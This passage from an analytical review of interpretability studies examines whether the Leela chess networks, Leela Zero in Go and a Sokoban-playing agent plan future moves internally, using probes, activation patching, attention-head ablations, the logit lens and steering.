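Cruz trained separate probes for each move and each layer. In the sets 12345 and 1123456, where most moves have their own target square, the probes are more accurate in later layers and less accurate for moves further ahead. For the 7th move, the probe does only slightly better on Leela than on a copy with random weights. That result gives little support to Cruz's claim that Leela considers moves "up to seven moves ahead".

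In the set 12345, accuracy generally peaks at layer 13 for both the player's and the opponent's moves. Jenner and colleagues' probe for the 3rd move peaked after layer 12, but on a different mixture of puzzles, so little can be concluded from the one-layer difference between these averages. The shared peak matters more, because the peaks would be staggered if each move had its own layer and faded once the network had finished processing it.

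All the curves could peak at the same late layer even if Leela found the moves one after another, because information can stay on a square after it gets there. To test whether it did, a researcher would have to compare the layers at which each curve first rises above its own control. The control must be specific to the move because the random network scores notably higher on the 1st and 2nd moves than on later ones. Cruz suggests common patterns in chess openings as an explanation. Another possibility is that the first two moves depend on pieces that are already where they need to be, which makes the moves easier to predict from the raw position. In either case, a fixed accuracy threshold would make these two moves seem to appear at too early a layer.

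The opponent's 4th move is harder to read than the player's 5th, which is an exception to the decline with distance. Cruz thinks Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The puzzles may also contribute. A Lichess puzzle gives the player only one good move at each turn, but the opponent may have several equally bad replies, and the annotation records only one of them. The filter required the 2nd move to be predictable but not the 4th.

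This matters for forward unrolling, in which a network computes the 4th move before the 5th. The probing results give no sign that each move becomes clear before the next, although a network could still compute the moves in that order and store the 4th in a form that a simple probe decodes poorly.

### How much each square matters

Cruz next patched the target squares, one layer at a time, in every puzzle set with at least 50 examples. His curves have the same broad shape as those for the 3rd move, and patching the squares of later moves has its effect in the middle layers. He doesn't report the peak layer for each move, so his patching results show only roughly which layer the 5th move appears in.

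Patching the 5th move's square noticeably lowers the log-odds of the correct move in most five-move sets, but the effect is strong in 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. Cruz noticed that the effect of patching the 3rd move's square varies in the same way. The effect depends on the pattern formed by three consecutive moves (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up). In his notation, A, B and C stand for different squares.

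| Pattern | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the follow-up's square | 3rd-move example | 5th-move example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | strong | 112 | 11223 |
| ABC | The reply and the follow-up both go to new squares | moderate | 123 | 11234 |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that just replied | weak | 122 | 11233 |

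A plausible reason for this order is that the sacrifice in an AAC line depends on its follow-up. If patching destroys the information about that follow-up, the sacrifice just loses a piece.

The order holds less well for the 7th move. Among sets that begin with the same four digits, ACC again has the smallest effect, but AAC and ABC have about equal effects. The effects are small and vary a good deal from set to set. Cruz places the 7th move near the limit of Leela's lookahead.

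Comparing the timing of near and distant moves requires holding the pattern constant. A 3rd-move curve from the 112 puzzles and a 5th-move curve from the 11233 puzzles differ in both distance and pattern, so an effect of pattern could easily be mistaken for an effect of distance.

The opponent's 2nd and 4th moves did not matter much in any set when they had squares of their own, which extends the earlier puzzle of the missing reply to longer lines. Cruz also explains why patching the remaining squares suddenly does more damage in the last layer. The extra damage usually comes from one square, the target of the move that Leela ranks highest on the altered board. Copying that square's vector into the original run just before the policy head reads it presumably gives that move a high score.

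### Three distances, one layer

L12H12, the attention head that links the 3rd move's square to the 1st's in many 112 puzzles, also handles later moves. Cruz zeroed individual attention weights in this head to see which links mattered in longer lines.

| Link in L12H12 | Sets where Cruz found it |
|---|---|
| 3rd move's square to 1st | 112 and longer lines that begin with 112; more weakly in five-move lines that begin with 123 |
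| 5th move's square to 1st | 11223 and 11112; more weakly in 11234 |
| 5th move's square to 3rd | 11223 and 12223 |
| 7th move's square to 1st | 1123334, 1111234 and 1123456, with a small effect |

These links are the study's strongest evidence about timing. They all belong to one head in layer 12, so the transfers occur at the same depth, even though the moves come two, four and six plies after the one Leela has to choose. Some of the links also go straight to the 1st move's square. In a strict backward chain, information about the 7th move would pass to the 5th move's square, then the 3rd's, then the 1st's, and each transfer would need its own layer.

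The reason is that L12H12, like any attention head, reads the layer 11 output for all 64 squares before it writes to any of them. Information it moves from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's therefore arrives too late to be included in what it moves from the 3rd's to the 1st's, and can't go any further until layer 13.

Another head Cruz describes, L13H3 in layer 13, could provide that second leg. It carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's in certain lines that open with a capture on the 1st move's square, including 11223. In 11223, information about the 5th move could therefore go to the 3rd move's square in layer 12 and on to the 1st's in layer 13, which would be a short piece of a step-to-depth match. Cruz did not test for this relay. An experiment could cut the layer 12 link from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's and check whether L13H3 contributed less. Even if the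 relay exists, it runs alongside a direct link from the 5th move's square to the 1st's in the same puzzles, and Cruz found L13H3 less important than the two main heads in layer 12.

The other main head, L12H17, also carries information almost exclusively from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's, but it matters only in longer lines. Cruz reports that it matters most in lines that open with a capture on the 1st move's square and whose 4th and 5th moves land on different squares, above all when the 5th returns to the 1st move's square, as in 11231. However, his list of sets that respond strongly to the head includes 11222 and 12223, which don't fit that description. L12H12 has more effect in lines that end in mate, and L12H17 in lines that don't. Different kinds of tactic therefore use different heads in the same layer.

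So Leela does not deliver information about future moves one move per layer. It could still have computed those moves in different layers and then sent the results together to the 1st move's square in layer 12. A chain through the earlier layers should involve some earlier heads, but the heads that stand out when Cruz patches them one by one are in layers 11 to 13. However, the chain might be spread over many heads, each with too small an effect to notice. In several sets, including 12233 and 12234, no single head stands out.

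### Where the rule breaks

Cruz proposes that L12H12 responds to the AAC pattern wherever it occurs in a line, responds more weakly to ABC, and does not respond to ACC. When a line contains AAC twice, the later occurrence usually takes precedence. For instance, moves 1 to 3 and moves 3 to 5 of 11223 both form AAC, and the head's link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square is weaker there than in any other five-move line that begins with 112.

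The set 12334 contradicts this. Its last three moves form AAC, so the head should carry information away from the 5th move's square, but Cruz points out that it carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's instead. In 12344, the first three moves form ABC and should produce a weak link from the 3rd move's square, but Cruz finds none and concludes that the head is "doing something else entirely". In 1112345 and 1234567, the head moves information between squares that belong to no move in the line.

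These exceptions weaken the rule about which link appears in which puzzle. They weaken the timing finding less, because a link in L12H12 belongs to layer 12 whichever squares it connects. They suggest that Cruz has described only part of what the head does. He derived the rule from the same puzzle sets he uses to support it, and with so many sets and three patterns, some agreement would occur by chance. Testing the rule on new puzzles would be fairer.

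### Two rival lines

Players who look ahead normally compare several moves, so Cruz also examined positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. In both lines, the reply and the follow-up each had to have a probability of at least 70%. One of the lines had to be the principal variation. He excluded mates and required the two first moves and the two follow-ups to land on four different squares. The altered boards for patching had to suit both lines. These criteria left 609 of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles.

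The labels now have six digits, three for each line. In 123425, the main line uses squares 1, 2 and 3, and the rival line uses 4, 2 and 5. Cruz shows patching results for four sets, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, which together make up fewer than half of the 609. The set with 71 puzzles is 123425.

Patching the rival's first square consistently raised the odds of the main first move, and vice versa. Patching the square of the rival's follow-up often had the same effect, but a weaker one. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers several lines and weighs their longer-term consequences.

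Part of the effect arises because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. Suppose two rival moves have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If patching cuts the rival's weight to a third, the main move rises to 45/70, or 64%, although nothing inside the network has changed in its favour. The result for the follow-up's square therefore shows that the rival move depended on its own follow-up. This is evidence of lookahead in both lines, but the network needn't compare them before the policy head's final step.

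L12H12's behavior is consistent with that reading. Where both lines have the AAC pattern, it carries information from each follow-up's square to the matching first move's square, with no significant links from one line to the other. Both transfers happen in layer 12. Leela handles two lines in the same layers as one, whereas a program that searched them one after the other would need extra time for the second.

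L12H12 separates the lines less cleanly when both end in mate. Cruz found no Lichess puzzles in which two first moves both force mate in two, so he composed some by hand. L12H12 linked each mating square to its own first move and also to the first move of the other line. In one of these positions, Leela played neither mate and the links were faint. Cruz then changed the position to discourage the rook moves that Leela preferred. Leela now favoured the mates, and the links became much stronger. These are only a few constructed positions, and they may well be unlike anything in Leela's training.

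### Planning or pattern matching

Cruz says he can't tell from his experiments whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. He adds that chess may not be representative of other planning tasks and that he had too few seven-move puzzles to examine every type.

His best argument for a general procedure is that the same head responds to the same pattern at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and sometimes 5 to 7. If a network had memorised each combination separately, it is not obvious why it would reuse the head. But p.b.'s objection applies here too, because a network could learn to recognise a sacrifice followed by a threat at any point in a line. The exceptions to his rule fit pattern recognition at least as well as they fit planning. Cruz suggests testing Leela on positions absent from its training data, or on chess with slightly altered rules.

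### A newer Leela network

The exact layer where a transfer happens may also depend on the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a later Leela model that also has fifteen layers, but wider ones, with 1,024 numbers per square and 32 attention heads each. Instead of probing for chosen facts, they trained a simplified substitute for each attention and feed-forward component. Each substitute breaks the component's output into 16,384 possible *features*, or recurring patterns of activity, only 30 of which are active on any square. The researchers then removed features one at a time to see which ones changed the probability of a given move.

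They applied this to the forced mate that begins with knight to g6. A cluster of features for rook attacks is active on h4, the square of the later mate, and features in layer 14 carry information from there back to g6. Information moves in the same direction as in the older network, but here at least part of the transfer happens in the last layer. The layer where the transfer happens, such as layer 12, is evidently specific to one trained network.

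In one defensive position, the opponent threatens mate on h7, and BT4 answers with a knight move that guards the square. At h7, a feature in layer 13 represents that the knight can defend the square, and a feature in layer 14 carries that information back to the square the knight will move to. This two-stage sequence resembles the outward and return transfers that forward unrolling predicts. However, Lin and colleagues did not measure how often such a sequence occurs or follow the 5th and 7th moves through the layers.

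Another example shows why naming a single layer can be misleading. In a position with a queen mate on h7, the mate depends on a bishop on d3, and three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's control of h7 to that square. Their effects on the network point in nearly the same direction, so the same information arrives three times. Removing the d3 link from all three features lowers the mating move's probability only from 28.75% to 23.35%. This example concerns a piece already in place, but if Leela treats future moves in the same way, there may be no single layer at which one of them arrives.

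The BT4 study also supports Cruz's picture of rival lines. For each position, the researchers compared the 100 most influential features behind Leela's top two moves. On average, the features common to both made up about 7% of the total, and less than 2% when the network was confident. The two computations seem to run largely in parallel. However, the method is weak on questions of timing, because its substitutes for the attention components reproduce the originals least well in the middle layers, where the 3rd move's square mattered most in the older network.

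Without tree search, BT4 solves fewer ordinary Lichess mate puzzles as the mates get longer: 97.0% for mate in two, 89.0% for mate in three, 77.6% for mate in four and 70.7% for mate in five. A mate in four is seven moves long, counting both players' moves, so BT4 solves most puzzles at the distance where Cruz's probe barely beat its control on the older network. However, these puzzles were not selected to defeat a weaker network, and BT4 may find many of the right moves without representing the end of the line.

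*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) relates layer depth to the skill level at which a chess transformer plays. If stronger play draws on later layers, the timing of lookahead could shift with playing strength even within one network. Testing this would require tracking a future move through the layers at each skill level.

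## What Leela would play at each layer

Sandmann and colleagues examined which 1st move Leela would play if its output were taken after each layer, whereas patching and probing track a future move through the network. Leela's play improves fastest in the last three layers, starting at the layer where L12H12 passes on information about the 3rd move. In thousands of puzzles, however, an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the full network plays a different move.

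### Reading a move from an unfinished computation

Leela normalises its running vector twice in every layer, and each normalisation multiplies the vector's 768 entries by different learned factors. A vector sent straight from L5 to the policy head would skip eighteen of these normalisations.

The adapted logit lens therefore keeps the later normalisations and silences everything else. With the attention output at zero, the first half of a layer reduces to

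**h**′ = LayerNorm(α**h**) = **γ** ⊙ (**h** − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, **γ** holds the learned factors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The constant α cancels because scaling a vector also scales its standard deviation. The second half of the layer reduces in the same way. Sandmann and colleagues recompute μ and σ for the shortened computation.

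A normal LayerNorm also adds a learned offset, which the researchers removed because they count it as a contribution from the later layer. Keeping the offsets makes little difference, changing the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

### Three phases of playing strength

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the shortened networks make sensible moves by having them play one another. Of the sixteen versions, one chose its moves from the encoded board before any layer had run, and the other fifteen each stopped after a different layer. Each pair played 200 standard openings from both sides, always choosing the top-ranked move. A Leela policy network with a known rating also played, to fix the rating scale. The researchers later ran the sixteen versions as bots on Lichess.

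| Move read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded board | 351 | 545 |
| L0 | 609 | 631 |
| L5 | 993 | 815 |
| L10 | 1082 | 860 |
| L11 | 1117 | 946 |
| L12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| L13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| L14 (full network) | 2268 | 2099 |

In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. Layers L1 to L5 add 384 Elo points. L6 to L10 add only 89, so the L10 version should score about 63% against the L5 version. L14 alone adds 598, so the L14 version should score about 97% against the L13 version.

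Sandmann and colleagues describe fast improvement up to L5, a plateau up to about L10, and a steep rise from about L11. The tournament ratings suggest that the rise starts slightly later, since L11 adds only 35 points and L12 adds 239. The Lichess ratings show the same late jump, but they are rough for the early layers because Lichess lets bots play only other bots, and few of those are weak enough to be a good match.

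In most positions, Leela reorders its candidate moves in the later layers. The ratings alone can't establish this, because they would also fit a network that settles on a move early and slowly becomes surer of it. The researchers therefore took 10,000 positions from games between chess programs and measured how widely each layer spread its probability over the legal moves and how well its ranking of them agreed with the final one. The spread hardly changed with depth, but agreement stayed low until about L12 and then rose sharply.

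This is evidence against gradual refinement, but only for the choice of the 1st move. The 3rd move could still build up gradually on its own square, where the lens would not show it. The evidence is also less clear-cut than the rankings suggest, because the median probability of the move Leela finally chooses grows roughly linearly through the middle layers and then grows faster.

### From captures to a knight sacrifice

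One mate in two shows the reordering move by move. Black checks with a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and Black's rook moves to h6 and mates along the h-file, which the pawn has just left.

| Move read after | Top-ranked move | Its probability | Knight to g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded board | Queen to f2 | 24% | 7% |
| L0 | Queen takes on e5 | 23% | under 1% |
| L4 | Queen takes on b2 | 28% | under 1% |
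| L6 | Knight to g3 | 27% | 27% |
| L9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% | 19% |
| L11 | Knight to g3 | 39% | 39% |
| L12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| L13 | Knight to g3 | 49% | 49% |
| L14 (full network) | Knight to g3 | 88% | 88% |

From L0 to L5 the top move is always a capture. The winning sacrifice ranks first from L6 to L8, but at L9 and L10 the top move is a queen check that loses the queen for nothing. The sacrifice returns to first place at L11, drops again at L12 and is back on top by the end. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a progression through chess heuristics of increasing complexity, which is a fair outline, although the progression is not steady.

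The rook move at L12 is the most interesting entry for timing. The researchers read it as a positional move that puts pressure on the h-file, but it is also the 3rd move of the solution, made by the same rook from the same square. The policy head can score only moves that are legal now, and this one is. If the network has marked h6 as the square where the rook will give mate, that mark might also raise the policy head's score for moving the rook there immediately. The move's probability climbs from 10% at L10 to 52% at L12, where L12H12 sends information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's, and then falls to 10% at L13. A single puzzle can't establish this explanation, but it would be easy to check whether 3rd moves that are already legal tend to peak around L12.

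The pattern differs in other puzzles. In one with a winning knight fork, the right move stays below 3% from L3 to L12, reaches 24% at L13 and finishes at 65%. In others, the right move ranks first almost from the start.

### The late rise and the 3rd move

The jump in strength at L12 may be connected to the transfer of information about the 3rd move, which Jenner and colleagues located in the same layer. The plateau before L12 is also consistent with this. Around L10, the output depends heavily on the 3rd move's square, but the policy head scores the 1st move from that move's own two squares, so the information can't improve the lens's answer until it reaches them.

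Agreement in timing doesn't show that the transfer causes the rise, and there are reasons to doubt that the transfer accounts for most of it. The tournament consists of whole games from standard openings, whereas Jenner and colleagues measured L12H12 on 2.5% of Lichess puzzles, chosen for being tactically hard. Even in those puzzles, cutting the head's link did serious damage in only somewhat more than a tenth of the positions. Most of the improvement also comes after layer 12, with gains of 314 points in L13 and 598 in L14. The lens may also favour late layers for a reason unrelated to chess, because their output is closest to the form the policy head was trained on.

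Settling whether the transfer explains the jump would take an intervention. If it does, cutting the transfer during tournament games should push the L12 version back towards 1117. Sandmann and colleagues ran this kind of experiment, but on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

### Puzzles solved and then lost

They call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. The full network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and their figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 are forgotten. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, with ten or fifteen layers.

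For closer study, the researchers searched the whole puzzle database and collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Like Jenner and colleagues, they filtered for hard puzzles with a predictable reply, but their reported thresholds are somewhat stricter. They also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played. Leela can therefore finish each combination once it has begun, but doesn't start it.

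In 87.3% of the puzzles Leela misses, the solution involves a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct moves give check. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Nearly half of the solutions end in mate, and about half of those are mates in two.

The definition is broad, since a move can qualify by ranking first at any one of fifteen earlier readings. In one forgotten mate in two, Black must sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1. This move already ranks first after L0, with 46%, and the next three moves are also queen captures. A bias towards captures explains this early lead much better than a mate worked out in a single layer. The move then reaches 88% at L12, drops to 31% at L13 and ends at 6%, while the full network's top move is a queen retreat to c8.

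Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three lookahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles, because an early layer could prefer the correct move by luck, without using the 3rd move. The 3rd move's square again matters most in the middle to late layers and loses importance after L11. Cutting L12H12's link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square again lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probe, which receives the target square of the correct 1st move, finds the 3rd move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of this gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, because the same probe on a network with random weights also does worse on the forgotten puzzles.

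These results show that the information is present and somewhat influences a move that Leela then rejects. In a more telling experiment, the researchers cut the same link but read the answer at L13, before the rejection. They selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at L13 and patching the 3rd move's square had an unusually large effect, then compared several cuts.

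| Attention weights set to zero | Puzzles in which the correct move loses first place at L13 |
|---|---|
| L12H12's link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's | 29.9% |
| L12H12's other 4,095 weights | 9.8% |
| The strongest other single weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The same 3rd-to-1st link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

This is causal evidence that the transfer helps the network rank the correct move first in many of these puzzles. It also shows why cutting one link understates the role of the 3rd move, because L13H3 can partly compensate for the loss of L12H12. The correct move is often only narrowly ahead at L13, with a median probability of 39%, so small disturbances can move it out of first place. The control cuts account for this. But the experiment covers only selected tactical puzzles and doesn't show how much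 of the rise in tournament strength comes from the same transfer.

### The last feed-forward network

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the attention step of L14, the last layer, and only that layer's feed-forward network displaces it. At L13, the correct move ranks first in 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, or about 44%. The final attention step therefore seems to move more solutions into first place, just before the feed-forward network displaces them.

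In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela plays. This evaluation comes from a new run with the sacrifice already on the board, so it doesn't show that the network had found the win from the puzzle position. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. In the single pass that determines Leela's move, both the policy and value heads therefore mostly miss the win.

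The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. To test this, they took handwritten measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and calculated how each layer's choices would change them on average. For a measure *c* and a layer's move probabilities *P*(*m*),

preference = Σ *P*(*m*) · [*c*(position after *m*) − *c*(position before)], summed over all legal moves *m*

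Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent or expose the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on keeping Leela's own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then calculated which direction in a layer's activations most strongly raises such a preference in the final output, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the network ran. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, using a change at L13 half as large as the layer's average activation. It raised the share of solved puzzles in the general set from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%. Random directions helped far less.

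Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned priors for safe play override solutions that lookahead has found. The steering result supports the claim about safe play. It is weaker evidence that the network had already found the solutions, because the same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Nearly nine in ten solutions in the collection are sacrifices, so a more reckless network will find more of them whether or not it has looked ahead. Ordinary games would be a better test because many tempting sacrifices fail in them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how the network implements its preference for safety.

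Leela's policy head learns to imitate the visit counts of a tree search, and that search rarely avoids these sacrifices. The researchers ran it on every forgotten puzzle with its original training settings. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. By the measure used in training, L13's answer was closer to the search result than the final answer was in 77.5% of cases. The last layer therefore usually makes Leela worse at its own training task in these positions. They were probably absent from its training games, and caution presumably helps in most of the positions that were present.

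Jenner and colleagues left open how Leela combines lookahead with simple heuristics. Forgotten puzzles show one way the combination can fail, and they make it harder to tell at which layer Leela decides on a move. In the mate that starts with a queen capture on f1, the correct move first leads at L0, makes its largest later gain from L11 to L12, and loses its lead in L14. Cutting L12H12's link in this puzzle lowers the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a log-odds reduction of 1.79. That is a large effect by the standards of the patching experiments, but Leela plays the wrong move with or without the link. The layer at which a future move becomes readable or influential is therefore not necessarily the layer that determines what the network plays.

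### Ladders in Go

An earlier study of the Go program Leela Zero found a similar gap between an early signal and a late decision, in a forced sequence of moves that can be much longer than a chess combination. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group by occupying every free point next to it. In a *ladder*, the attacker keeps leaving a group with one free point, and the defender keeps extending the group. The stones zigzag across the board until they hit the edge, where the attacker captures them all. If one of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, already lies in the path, the group escapes, so the attacker should continue only if there isn't one.

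Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for where Leela Zero detects the breaker. The network has forty layers, each with 256 *channels*, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board. Without tree search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of about 40% on boards with no breaker and 3% on matching boards with one. Du then ran the network on boards without a breaker and inserted activations from the matching boards with one. An effect of 100% means the ladder move's log-probability fell to its value with a breaker.

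Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most influential channel. Each layer of this network can carry information at most two points across the board in any direction, so in Du's example a breaker can't affect the ladder move before the fourth layer. Channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards by then, which is about as early as the architecture allows.

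When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, Leela Zero's choice of move changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. The channel seems to register a stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network must determine whether a ladder is heading towards it. Each ladder direction has a separate channel of this kind. These channels are therefore not evidence that Leela Zero plays out the ladder in its first five layers.

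The choice of move develops much later. Layers before the tenth affect the probability of the ladder move almost entirely through later layers. Du also passed intermediate activations through the policy head, as in the logit lens. On two example boards, the strongest moves already stood out by layer 10, but the output as a whole did not look much like the final output until after layer 30.

A ladder needs four moves, two by each side, to advance one point diagonally, while information in the network can advance two points per layer. One layer can therefore cover the ground of eight moves, so the network doesn't need a separate layer for each move. Du's choice of test positions also suggests that the network doesn't extend the ladder step by step. A general procedure for following the zigzag should work about equally well at any starting length, but Du used only two starting lengths because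 the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less well. Du attributes the trouble with long ladders to their rarity in the training games, since players seldom play ladders out.

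## How a Sokoban plan forms across internal ticks

Bush and colleagues found that a DRC(3,3) agent's plan for a Sokoban level becomes more accurate over successive ticks, even while the agent stands still. In some of the levels they show, a box's route grows backward from its target, so the last pushes appear in the network before the first.

A plan is easier to follow in the Sokoban network than in Leela. Every tick reuses the same layers, so researchers can apply one probe to the same layer at each tick and watch the plan change.

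### A plan made of arrows

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about every square of the 8 × 8 board. *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The researchers can label the squares only after an episode ends, because the labels depend on the agent's later moves.

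Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of a target and the agent is going to push it straight there. The box's square and the next two squares then have the label "right" for box pushes, and the target has "never", since the box will stay on it. Drawn as arrows, the labels form a route from the box to the target. The arrows the probes decode mostly form connected routes too. Mistakes are usually in the agent's own path, especially where it walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues suspect the agent plans the box routes first and fills in its own movements afterwards.

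Since the labels don't include times, the arrows show the order of one box's pushes but not which of two boxes the agent will move first. To check whether the agent also keeps a timed list of actions, Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer at once to predict its action at each of the next ten steps. These probes had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the single-square version, yet they did only slightly better than similar probes trained on the board. The agent apparently keeps no such list, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. Since no part of the network is known to represent "the fifth action", researchers can time only when the squares of a route appear in the plan.

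### Scoring the decoded plan

Each layer of the agent has a long-term memory, its *cell state*, with 32 numbers for every square. If **g**(*x*,*y*) stands for these numbers, the single-square probe computes a score for each of the five values *k*:

score*ₖ*(*x*,*y*) = **w***ₖ* · **g**(*x*,*y*)

The probe predicts the value with the highest score. Its 160 parameters are in the five weight vectors **w***ₖ*, which are the same for every square. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The probes read the cell state after the last of the three ticks in each game step.

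Plain accuracy would be a misleading measure, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares and a probe could do well by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used F1 scores. For each value, *precision* is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are right, and *recall* is the share of the squares with that value that the probe finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

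The *macro F1* is the plain average of the five F1 scores, so each direction counts as much as "never". For example, on box pushes, a baseline probe given only one square of the board scores 0.96 on "never", 0.31 on "right" and zero on the other three directions, so its macro F1 is 0.25.

Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues report for the separate values gives these macro F1s:

| What the probe reads | Agent's path, one square | Agent's path, 3 × 3 squares | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 × 3 squares |
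|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Board only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The board-only baseline is a weak control because a single square can be in only seven states, such as wall, box or empty target, which leaves little to predict from. The 3 × 3 version scores about twice as high but still leaves out most of a long route. Jenner and colleagues' control for Leela, a copy of the network with random weights, would be stricter, because even random layers mix in some information from the rest of the board. The closest substitute here is a set of probes that Bush and colleagues trained on early versions of the agent, whose scores rise during the first part of the agent's training.

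The single-square probe is most accurate on layer 2, but the advantage nearly disappears when the probe can also read the neighbouring squares. Layers 1 and 3 therefore seem to hold about as much of the plan as layer 2, with some of it stored in neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that all three layers refine the same plan. The table can't show when the plan forms, because most of the tested positions come from the middle of an episode, when each layer's memory may contain a plan that the agent formed many ticks earlier.

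### Fifteen ticks without a move

To watch a plan form, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes. After every tick, they decoded the plan from the top layer and compared it with what the agent later did. The board does not change while the agent waits, so the correct labels stay the same and scores can be compared across ticks.

The macro F1 rises over the 15 ticks for both the agent's path and the box pushes. A repeat of the experiment showed the same improvement in all three layers. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the work by its first author, explains that a plan built step by step should become more accurate with extra time, whereas there would be no particular reason for this if the agent were looking up a remembered response to the level.

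The score measures agreement with the agent's later behavior, not the quality of the plan. Because the agent's actions after waiting depend on its memory at tick 15, the curve would also rise if the agent gradually settled on a bad plan and then followed it. Separately, Bush and colleagues found that the agent solves more medium and hard levels when it has thinking steps, which is evidence that waiting helps.

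The probes could also underestimate the plan's quality after the first and second ticks of a step. They were trained on the cell state after the third tick, and the network may store the same plan slightly differently before then. That could lower the scores at the first two ticks, but it wouldn't explain an improvement from the third tick of one step to the third tick of the next.

An average curve can't show that step *k* of a plan appears at tick *k*. Suppose every route has five pushes and the share of correctly decoded pushes rises by 20 percentage points at each of five ticks. The curve would look the same whether the agent added one push per tick starting at the box, added one per tick starting at the target, or, as with the averages over chess puzzles, formed whole routes at once, a fifth of them at each tick.

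To tell these apart, researchers would have to record each push's place in the route and the first tick at which the probe decodes it correctly. Bush and colleagues don't report such a comparison. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a suitable measure. It decodes whole plans from a language model that navigates a grid, before and after the model reasons, and reports *prefix accuracy*, the share of episodes in which the first *N* decoded actions all match the plan. Researchers could apply this measure to a box's route after every tick. If the route grew forward, the correct prefix would get longer over the ticks. If it grew backward, even the first push would stay wrong until the route reached the box.

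### Routes that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues also drew the decoded arrows for individual levels that they designed by hand to make the plans easy to see. Some drawings show each of the six ticks in the first two game steps.

In one level, the route for a box in the lower right grows backward from a nearby target. It gets longer from the first tick onward and reaches the box by the fifth. The final push, which moves the box onto the target, is therefore among the first to appear. The agent takes its first action after tick 3, before the route is complete.

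In another level, a route grows forward from the central box to a target in the lower right. Another route grows from both ends, extending forward from a box in the bottom right until it joins a piece that has grown backward from the top-right target.

Several routes can grow during the same tick. In one drawing, the routes to the two topmost targets both extend backward at tick 2. These pushes enter the plan together, but the agent will make them at different times because it can't push two boxes at once. In such a case, ticks can't match future moves one to one.

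Routes can also disappear. In one level, the decoded plan at ticks 1 to 3 sends both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target, which is the only one the upper-left box can reach. At ticks 4 and 5, the plan reroutes the lower-left box to a target in the top right. In another level, the plan after tick 1 sends a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent from getting behind it. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces the short one. When a push first appears, it can therefore be part of a plan that the agent never carries out.

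Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, and they compare the process to a parallel search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets. Incompatible routes might instead weaken each other until one remains, without a separate evaluation step. The drawings fit both explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues call the evidence for two-way search qualitative, though in a similar agent they found weights that extend routes in both directions.

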